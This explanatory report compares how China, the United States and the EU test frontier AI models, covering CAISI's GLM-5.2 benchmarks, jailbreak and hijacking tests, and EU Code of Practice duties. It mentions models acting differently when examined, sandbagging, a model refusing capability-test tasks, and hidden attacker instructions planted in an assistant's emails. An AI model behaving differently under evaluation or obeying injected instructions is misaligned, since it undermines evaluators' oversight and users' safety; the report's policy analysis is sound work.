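The framework doesn't name any models, but the last example matches the Hugging Face breach. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. That conclusion also applies to TC260's own standard for China's main assessment. A question-and-answer assessment relies on models responding to the examiner as they would to anyone else, and TC260 now acknowledges that some models respond differently when examined.

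The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might outpace people's ability to predict and control it. TC260 also wants research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. It is concerned that criminals could hack by giving an AI orders in plain language, and that agents could decide to attack something while pursuing a legitimate task. It lists the risks of agents separately, including stolen credentials and corrupted memories, and devotes a long appendix to managing them.

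The framework also discusses a problem that China's registration rules leave unresolved. TC260 points out that users of an open model can remove its safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders can't easily check safety rules that only the developer can see.

TC260 still describes innovation as the first priority and favours regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. Version 3.0 keeps those three criteria. The same model could therefore count as a low risk in a video game and a major risk in a power station.

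No company has to follow the framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0 non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Version 3.0 should also be non-binding, since the same committee wrote it and has no power to enforce it. After version 1.0, TC260 took a step toward such standards by publishing a plan in January 2025 that listed the ones it intended to write to put the framework into practice. By April 2026 it had not updated the plan for version 2.0, although it had made agent safety one of its priorities for the year.

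TC260's AI safety group, WG9, is now responsible for proposing a new system of standards. Its leaders include people from Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, so the group has ready access to people who have designed tests for deception and loss of control. If WG9 intends to make any of those tests part of a national standard, that should first appear in its next plan.

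## How the United States government measures models

In the public part of US testing, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, gives a model hard tasks and scores how many it completes or how far it gets. CAISI sets no pass mark and judges a score by comparing it with other models' scores. The classified part also measures hacking ability, but the government has published very little about how it does this.

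### What CAISI tests and who writes the tasks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the centre works. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. The tests came from several sources:

| What the test covers | Benchmark | Who wrote it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
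| | CTF-Archive | CAISI, from Arizona State University challenges | Yes |
| **Software engineering** | SWE-Bench Verified | OpenAI | Yes |
| | PortBench | CAISI | No |
| **Science** | FrontierScience | OpenAI | Yes |
| | GPQA Diamond | New York University researchers | Yes |
| **Mathematics** | Three sets of contest problems | CAISI, from student competitions | Yes |
| **Resistance to hijacking** | HijackEval | CAISI | No |
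| **Refusal of harmful requests** | Cyber and biology safeguard tests | CAISI | No |

Public benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can repeat the test. The low cost matters because the centre's budget is about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. But developers may have trained their models on the tasks, deliberately or not. OpenAI also wrote two of these benchmarks, and one of its models was in the comparison.

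CAISI tests biology less thoroughly than hacking. It checked whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The two science benchmarks include biology but measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they show little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

In October 2026 the centre gained a chemistry test, DualChem, which it developed with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Experts put together 600 "dual-use" questions, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Scale has kept the questions private. It tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models often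 identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Refusals were no more common where the risk was high and the benefit low, although researchers had expected them to be.

Scale presents DualChem as a way to study *uplift*, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. A model's correct answers are only indirect evidence of uplift, because a novice who has them may still fail in the laboratory. Measuring uplift directly requires a trial that compares people who use the model with people who don't.

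CAISI's mandate also requires it to develop tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, which have expertise in weapons that a standards agency lacks. Outsiders cannot easily tell what these agencies contribute. The GLM-5.2 assessment does not credit any of them with a benchmark.

### How GLM-5.2 did

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, at the reduced numerical precision that Z.ai seems to use for its customers. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, with their system-level safeguards off for the capability tests.

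The main comparison models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also has open weights, and three closed US models. These were the scores, in per cent, with standard errors:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench** | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| **CTF-Archive** | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
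| **PortBench** | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| **SWE-Bench Verified** | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| **FrontierScience** | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| **GPQA Diamond** | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

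Scores differed most on the hacking tests. ExploitBench awards up to 16 "flags" for each flaw, depending on how powerful an attack the model builds. CTF-Archive has 285 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The mathematics tests are now too easy to rank leading models, since every score was 95% or higher.

Small choices by the testers also affected the scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the later UK–US assessment of Kimi K3, compared with 21.4% earlier. A difference of a few points between two reports may therefore come from the testing rather than the models.

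### The rating scale

CAISI combines the benchmark results into a single rating with *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task at the same time, from the pattern of successes and failures. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

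The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds:

odds ratio = 10^(difference/400)

Chess players' Elo ratings use the same convention. A 200-point gain multiplies the odds by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If a model had a 50% chance at a task, its odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1, which is a chance of 3.2/4.2, or about 76%. The gain in percentage points depends on where the model starts:

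| Rating gain | Odds multiplied by | A 10% chance becomes | A 50% chance becomes | A 90% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 points** | 1.8 | 16% | 64% | 94% |
| **200 points** | 3.2 | 26% | 76% | 97% |
| **400 points** | 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| **800 points** | 100 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

CAISI fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and made a separate scale for hacking. This approach lets CAISI compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. It also lets CAISI estimate missing scores, such as DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive, which it estimated from a subset of the tasks.

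The charts of ratings show a 95% confidence interval for each model and a shaded band for the trend in each country's best models. The bar charts of individual benchmarks show standard errors, which are about half as wide. Readers who confuse the two will think the benchmark scores are more precise than they are. On PortBench, for instance, GLM-5.2's 95% interval runs from about 33% to 51% and DeepSeek's from about 33% to 54%, so the results don't establish which model is better.

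These intervals reflect the chance variation from testing a model on a limited number of tasks. They don't account for a badly chosen prompt, leaked answers or benchmarks that miss an important skill, and they depend on the statistical model being right. NIST published guidance in 2026 on a broader family of statistical models for analysing benchmark results. Executive Gov reports that these can measure uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods when evaluators specify them correctly.

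CAISI chose a simple version that gives each model one ability rating because it was easy to use and predicted results well. However, a single rating hides differences between skills. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are close on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 is 22 points ahead on CTF-Archive, so even a separate score for hacking would hide this difference.

The scale also does not define a level at which a model becomes dangerous, and it does not account for safeguards, running costs or whether anyone can download the weights. Two models with the same rating could therefore pose very different risks.

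### Public and private software tests

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI describes as uncontaminated.

The public test, SWE-Bench Verified, has 489 problems from 12 well-known open-source projects. The model reads a bug report or a request for a change and edits the code. Since the projects are public, a model may have seen the solutions in training. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and CAISI checks the new version with hidden test cases.

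GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which is private. Comparing percentages can mislead when one test is harder than the other, but the gap is still much larger on PortBench when the scores are converted to odds. On CAISI's scale, the gaps would be about 58 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 278 on PortBench.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't fit so well with the explanation that GLM-5.2 had memorised the public answers. By the same calculation, GLM-5.2 was about 138 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public test and 134 behind on the private one. If leaked answers had raised only GLM-5.2's score, it should have fallen further behind both US models on PortBench. Perhaps Opus 4.8 had also benefited from the public material, or perhaps GPT-5.5 is especially good at translating programs.

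PortBench is therefore good evidence against Z.ai's claim, but it doesn't measure contamination. To do that, CAISI would need new, private problems like those in SWE-Bench Verified.

### Resistance to misuse and hijacking

For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the US models' system-level filters back on to test what the public can use. It gave each model 30 requests for help with hacking for openly malicious or unauthorised purposes. It then repeated the requests with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against that model. Another AI model graded the answers.

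GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might not have gained much. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused, even though each task allowed up to 300 messages. This is probably because the tasks asked for a working attack without mentioning a malicious purpose, which a real attacker could also leave out.

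GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models, though fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI warns that all these results understate how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model, because its users can remove the refusals altogether.

Thirty public jailbreaks are also a fairly weak test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Their figures are for a different model, so they do not contradict CAISI's, but they do suggest that results depend heavily on which attacks are used.

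HijackEval tests whether an attacker can hijack a model that is working for a user. The model acts as an office assistant with invented emails, calendars and documents, in which CAISI has hidden an attacker's instructions. CAISI tried 31 public attacks and chose the best one for each situation in a separate trial run, as a real attacker might. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed US ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

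### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) announced another testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. A different division of NIST runs it. The programme measures how well models do useful work on data that is new to them, and has little to do with security.

Organisations can take part in two ways. A *data provider* submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and learns which models do the task best. A *model provider* submits a model and learns how it compares with others. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment so that developers can't train on it. The first three tasks involve analysing images or video for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

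CAISI looks for abilities that might threaten national security. AITE tests any model that a volunteer submits, in order of arrival, if it meets the technical rules, and none of AITE's first tasks involves hacking, weapons or jailbreaks. A model that could help criminals might therefore top the AITE rankings, or do badly for an unrelated reason such as being poor at reading images.

AITE is more clearly committed to openness. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do as well on other tasks as it does on the tests.

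### The classified cyber benchmark

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests under Executive Order 14409 as measuring whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The government has not published the tasks, the scoring method or the number of attempts a model gets.

Such details can change a result. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack the simulated company network. That counts as a dangerous ability if the threshold depends on whether a model *ever* succeeds, but it may not if the threshold depends on the average attempt. The testers' time limits and tools can also change the result.

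One argument for secrecy is that developers can't train on a test they have never seen. That is a good reason to keep the questions private, as PortBench and DualChem do, but not necessarily to classify them, though classification offers more protection. CAISI sends its private questions to closed models through cloud services, so it has to trust other companies not to keep them. Press reports say the new framework puts models in a high-security environment, which should reduce that risk if the classified tests take place there.

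A stronger argument for keeping tests secret is that attackers could use a good hacking test as a guide. ExploitBench can be public because it uses flaws that programmers have already fixed, and it tells the model which flaw to exploit. To test whether a model can discover new weaknesses in important systems, the NSA might want to use flaws that nobody has fixed. Publishing that test would put those systems at risk.

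The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. A published threshold could tempt a developer to keep a model's score just below it, but the process is voluntary, so a developer can already avoid the review by not asking for one.

The main drawback of secrecy, as Mingyan Liu argued for the Federation of American Scientists, is that outsiders can't find mistakes. CAISI published its prompt for the mathematics problems and the prompt's effect, so other researchers can judge whether the comparison was fair. If a similar choice pushed a model below the classified threshold, the model could be released without the early access meant to help defenders prepare. An error in the other direction might delay the developer's release by up to 30 days. The NSA's experts may catch such errors.

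The government could reduce this drawback without revealing any tasks. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes each of its private benchmarks in a paragraph and gives scores and standard errors for PortBench. The NSA could publish the same kind of description, including the number of tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts allowed. There is a good case for keeping the questions secret, but the case for keeping the method secret is much weaker. The agency could also release old tasks once their flaws are fixed.

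### Dangerous ability and acceptable answers

Unlike a high score on ExploitBench, which is a warning, a high score on China's required assessment is reassuring, because that assessment checks whether a model's answers are acceptable.

A question-and-answer test like China's could detect that GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious questions, but miss that it will work on the ExploitBench attacks.

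CAISI's tests, in turn, omit some risks that China's assessment covers. The GLM-5.2 assessment does not cover defamation, discrimination or bad medical advice. The Chinese results would be more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, but they are not public.

The Chinese and American systems are most similar in how they test refusals. China requires a sample of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. CAISI's cyber test has 30 requests, so one changed answer moves its result by more than three percentage points. CAISI also tries jailbreaks, which the Chinese standard does not require. CAISI tests closed models with their public filters on, while the Chinese pass mark applies to the model's answers before any outside filter changes them.

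## How the European Union divides testing between companies and the regulator

The AI Office checks how companies test their most capable models, but the companies choose most of the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU has no counterpart to China's 90% pass mark.

### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law identifies mainly by their training compute. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also attack their own models to look for weaknesses, and document these tests. According to both that text and activemind.legal's *Article 55*, they must also assess and reduce risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the models.

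Article 55 sets no benchmark, sample size or pass mark, so a company subject to it first has to work out what "state of the art" means. In China, by contrast, a company preparing for registration can count its acceptable answers and see whether it has enough.

Most of the available guidance is in the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that chapter, defines the state of the art in its glossary as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice", meaning the methods that model providers accept as the best. The companies' own practices therefore help determine what the law expects of them.

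Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission uses the Code to help judge these alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

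### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, which took nine months. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs. AI companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on several drafts. The companies had less formal control than the Chinese developers who helped draft China's standard.

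OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice, and Meta declined, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which is the one that deals with testing. As of January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies can join late, and signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

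Companies that sign the Code know roughly what officials will look for, because the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Meta did not sign and has no such assurance, but Article 55 still applies to it if it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

The chairs expected the chapter to affect only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one to keep the duties limited to the most advanced models.

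### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory first writes a *framework* describing how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and what protections it will add as its models improve. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before launching a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. In the framework, the company also forecasts when its models will become more dangerous than any it has now.

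**Identifying risks.** Every signatory has to consider four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on power grids.
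- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company also looks for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy, public mental health or democratic processes. Discrimination, a large part of China's assessment, is only one example that EU companies draw on at this stage. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

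The company divides each of the four compulsory risks into tiers of danger. The Code requires these tiers to be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one must be above the model's current level, so that the company can tell when the danger has increased. The Code gives no figures for any tier.

To evaluate the model, the company can choose among question sets, benchmarks, simulated environments, attack exercises and trials that measure how much the model helps people. It must also do some open-ended testing, since a fixed list of tasks will miss abilities that nobody expected. Its results should be accurate, repeatable and representative of how the model behaves outside the test.

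The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Evaluators have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. If criminals could retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, a company can't report that the model is harmless after testing only the version that refuses. Evaluators also have to give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use, and guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If the company relies on safeguards, it has to test them against jailbreaks and other attacks.

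The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, close to the 30-day maximum in the US framework.

The company uses the test results to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It then compares these estimates with its risk tiers, leaving a *safety margin* in case the tests missed something, the safeguards fail or the model improves after launch. If the risk is too high, the company must add protections and assess the model again before going ahead. It may also have to restrict the launch, cancel it or withdraw a model that is already on sale.

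The company prepares a Model Report for the AI Office before launching a model. In it, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report must also include all relevant test results, the scoring methods and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

Five examples show officials what a test looked like, but they are too few to verify a score. Suppose a software fault stopped the model from working properly in 10% of attempts and so made it look less capable. The chance that none of the five examples would contain the fault is

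0.9^5 ≈ 59%

The Office can ask for a larger sample, but it will do so only if someone suspects a problem or has time to check routinely.

### Outside evaluators

A company's staff may be reluctant to produce results that delay a launch, so the Code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, with enough time and access to do it properly.

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from insignificant gains, and the company must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. The earlier model must either have been through the full assessment or have already been on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025. This exception means companies don't have to run a new evaluation for every minor update. It shouldn't cover a new frontier model, which will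 normally score higher than its predecessors on those benchmarks.

The second exception applies when a company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company may then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies could use this exception as an excuse to avoid outside evaluation. However, few organisations have the skills to test for some risks, such as biological weapons, so a strict rule might delay a launch for reasons unrelated to the model.

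Deciding who counts as independent is also difficult. An evaluator must not depend financially on the company whose model it tests, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one AI company could find it hard to report bad results. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented the system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October but says its views may still change.

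### When the AI Office can run its own tests

The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, before the Office itself evaluates a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks.

The Office can investigate systemic risks after an alert from the scientific panel, but it doesn't need an alert to begin, and an alert does not oblige it to act. Panel members may carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf, and Article 92 itself does not prevent members who raised an alert from testing whether it was justified. The article does require the Commission to adopt detailed rules on choosing experts, which could address this problem.

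The AI Office needs suitable tests to evaluate models well. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help, divided into six contracts, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). In the tender notice, the Commission linked the work to its powers to monitor companies, evaluate models and restrict their availability. Five of the contracts concern particular risks: the four compulsory ones in the Code and wider effects on society.

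The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One of its partners, SecureBio, has also had a CAISI contract to develop biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). The US and EU may therefore end up with similar tests in this field, even though their laws are very different.

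The consulting firm Capgemini leads the work on hacking, joined by the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. They will build evaluation tools, design compliance checks and assess models when the AI Office asks, according to *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026). News of the contract came in November 2026, 18 months after the tender opened and three months after the Office gained its powers. The contract on wider social effects went to a group that includes the consultancy Technopolis, as Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* reports.

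### Whether an official evaluation has taken place

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had evaluated a model under Article 92. It could have started an evaluation without announcing it, but other evidence suggests that it was still at an earlier stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. It also describes an open letter from three campaign and research groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, which urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups would have had less reason to call for evaluations if any were already under way.

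EU agencies have tested Chinese open-weight models on secure computers, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The agencies seem to have been checking whether they could safely run the models themselves. The report does not connect the tests with Article 92.

The AI Office is also still working out what a thorough evaluation should involve. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on *embedded evaluations*, in which outsiders work inside an AI company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists basic questions, including how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and when a company may delay their findings. The evaluators would be independent, whereas Hungary's proposal would use EU staff.

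### Two companies with different tiers

An invented example shows how much freedom companies have. Providers A and B each test a new model on a simulated company network, similar to the one UK AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3. Each model takes over the whole network in 30 of 100 attempts, but the companies have set different tiers:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tier** | Succeeds in at least 10% of attempts | Succeeds in at least 60% of attempts |
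| **Reason** | An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success | Failed attempts set off alarms, so an unreliable attacker gets caught |
| **Safety margin** | Treats 5% as reaching the tier | Treats 45% as reaching the tier |
| **Outcome** | Only approved security firms get full access | Anyone can use the model, with ordinary filters |

Both companies can comply with the Code because their tiers are measurable and concern what the model can do, and because each company has explained its choice and left a safety margin. Provider A also has a higher tier, for attacks on well-defended networks, which its model has not reached. With 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for each model's success rate is about 21% to 39%, so Provider B's result is clearly below its threshold.

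The Code sets no common figure, so the AI Office could not object merely because B's tier is higher than A's. The Office also could not require B to use A's test or to wait for permission to launch.

It could object to poor measurement. If B had given its model fewer tools than a real attacker would have, the 30% would be too low and B would have broken the rules on elicitation. It could also object if B had made only ten attempts and seen three successes. That sample would be too small to estimate the success rate well, because a model with a true rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of such tests.

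The Office could also challenge B's reasoning. An attacker who sets off an alarm at one company can move on to the next. If each attack had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). Real companies have defenders, so the true figure might be much lower, but B would need evidence for that, which a simulation without defenders can't provide.

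The hardest question is whether the Office could reject the 60% figure itself. The Code requires "appropriate" tiers, and officials could argue that this one allows too much risk. But they would have to justify convincingly a different figure that appears in neither the law nor the Code, and they would probably need their own test results to do so.

Provider B would have more difficulty if it had raised its tier from 25% to 60% after seeing the result. The Code allows a company to update its framework if it records how and why. CSET argues that companies can't loosen their standards just before a launch because they have to define the tiers in advance, but this is true only of secret changes. Protection against recorded changes depends on somebody at the AI Office reading the company's explanation and questioning it.

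### Should companies set their own thresholds?

Critics object that companies set the standard they have to meet. The signatories of the open letter to EU leaders complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

Even a scoring rule can involve a judgement about safety. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused tasks in a test of its abilities. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This was cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures. If a model completes 40 tasks out of 100 and refuses 20, it scores 60% under OpenAI's rule and 40% under the other, which could place it in different tiers.

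OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, or tendency to behave as intended. Martino Lena argues that better testing would not settle whether that was acceptable, because people can agree on the measurements and still disagree about how much risk to take.

GovAI has a more practical complaint, that companies test for biological risks with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so officials can't easily compare the results. Evaluators also usually assume ordinary public use, and pay less attention to "trusted access" programmes that give selected users a less restricted version. GovAI is one of FAR.AI's partners in building tests for the AI Office, so it has a stake in how the Office uses them but is also well placed to know the problems.

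Defenders of the arrangement reply that fixed tests go out of date too quickly to put in law. The evidence for this is strong. CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, are already too easy to rank the leading models. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so a hacking test written into it could be useless for most of the time between reviews. Martino Lena accepts this, so the proposed taxonomy would leave the choices to the companies.

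A description of an unacceptable ability can stay useful much longer than a fixed set of test questions, which quickly becomes outdated. The AI Office could declare, for example, that a model needs strong safeguards if it can take over a typical small company's network without human help. Its contractors could then replace the simulated network used in the test whenever models learned to beat it for the wrong reasons, such as having seen the solution. Companies could still run their own tests and object if they thought the official one was misleading.

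The AI Office would need more people for this. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the new powers began, and the Code's chairs supported a proposal for 100 in the Office's safety unit. But companies have a much better claim to choose the tests than to choose the acceptable level of danger. They know their models better than any official does, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model or accepted the company's view of which risks are worth taking.

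## What happens after a test result

In China, a company can't legally release a chatbot to the public if the chatbot fails its pre-launch assessment. The United States and the European Union don't require a model to pass a test before launch, but both can act afterwards. The European Commission can order a company to change or withdraw a model, and can fine it. The US government has no law giving it these powers, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for 18 days by sending a letter about exports.

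### Registration and enforcement in China

A company whose application falls short can usually correct and resubmit it. But the Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, so the CAC can delay a launch for months without rejecting the application. Such a delay may harm the company more than a fine would, because models go out of date quickly.

The CAC continues to regulate a service after registration. Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider that finds illegal content in its service's output must stop it, remove it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Under Article 21, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. They can also impose fines under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more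 than 3,500 apps, agents and other products. The targets included "undressing" apps, so the figure is evidence that the CAC is an active regulator, but not that it acts on tests of dangerous abilities.

No Chinese rule ties a decision to a model's hacking score. The CAC could probably refuse or suspend a service on national security grounds, which the Measures mention in broad terms, but a company can't tell in advance how much hacking ability would be too much. Teng (2023) reported that the government had narrowed an earlier draft of the Measures to public services and left out research, partly to help the industry grow. A new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to better risk monitoring and oversight, according to AI Safety in China, but it sets no threshold. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that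 the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more binding rules and instead exerts influence through TC260's voluntary frameworks.

CAICT's certificates play no part in these decisions, and the Interim Measures do not mention them. A bank or city government could still ask for one in a tender. A company without a certificate would then lose the contract but could go on operating.

### DeepSeek's and MiniMax's own limits

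For the most severe risks, then, the decision to release a Chinese model rests largely with its developer. DeepSeek published its rules for such decisions on 3 December 2026. They cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers separately for each risk, by comparing it with other companies' models:

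| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the ordinary assessment |
| **L2** | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | Only with further analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| **L3** | At or above the frontier | Only with committee approval and a documented safety margin below a "red line" |

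DeepSeek assesses a downloadable model separately from a service on its website or API. Downloaded weights don't include the filters around a hosted model, so DeepSeek runs its tests without those filters on every model it plans to publish. At L2, it also considers releasing the model in stages and prefers safeguards that still work after release (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

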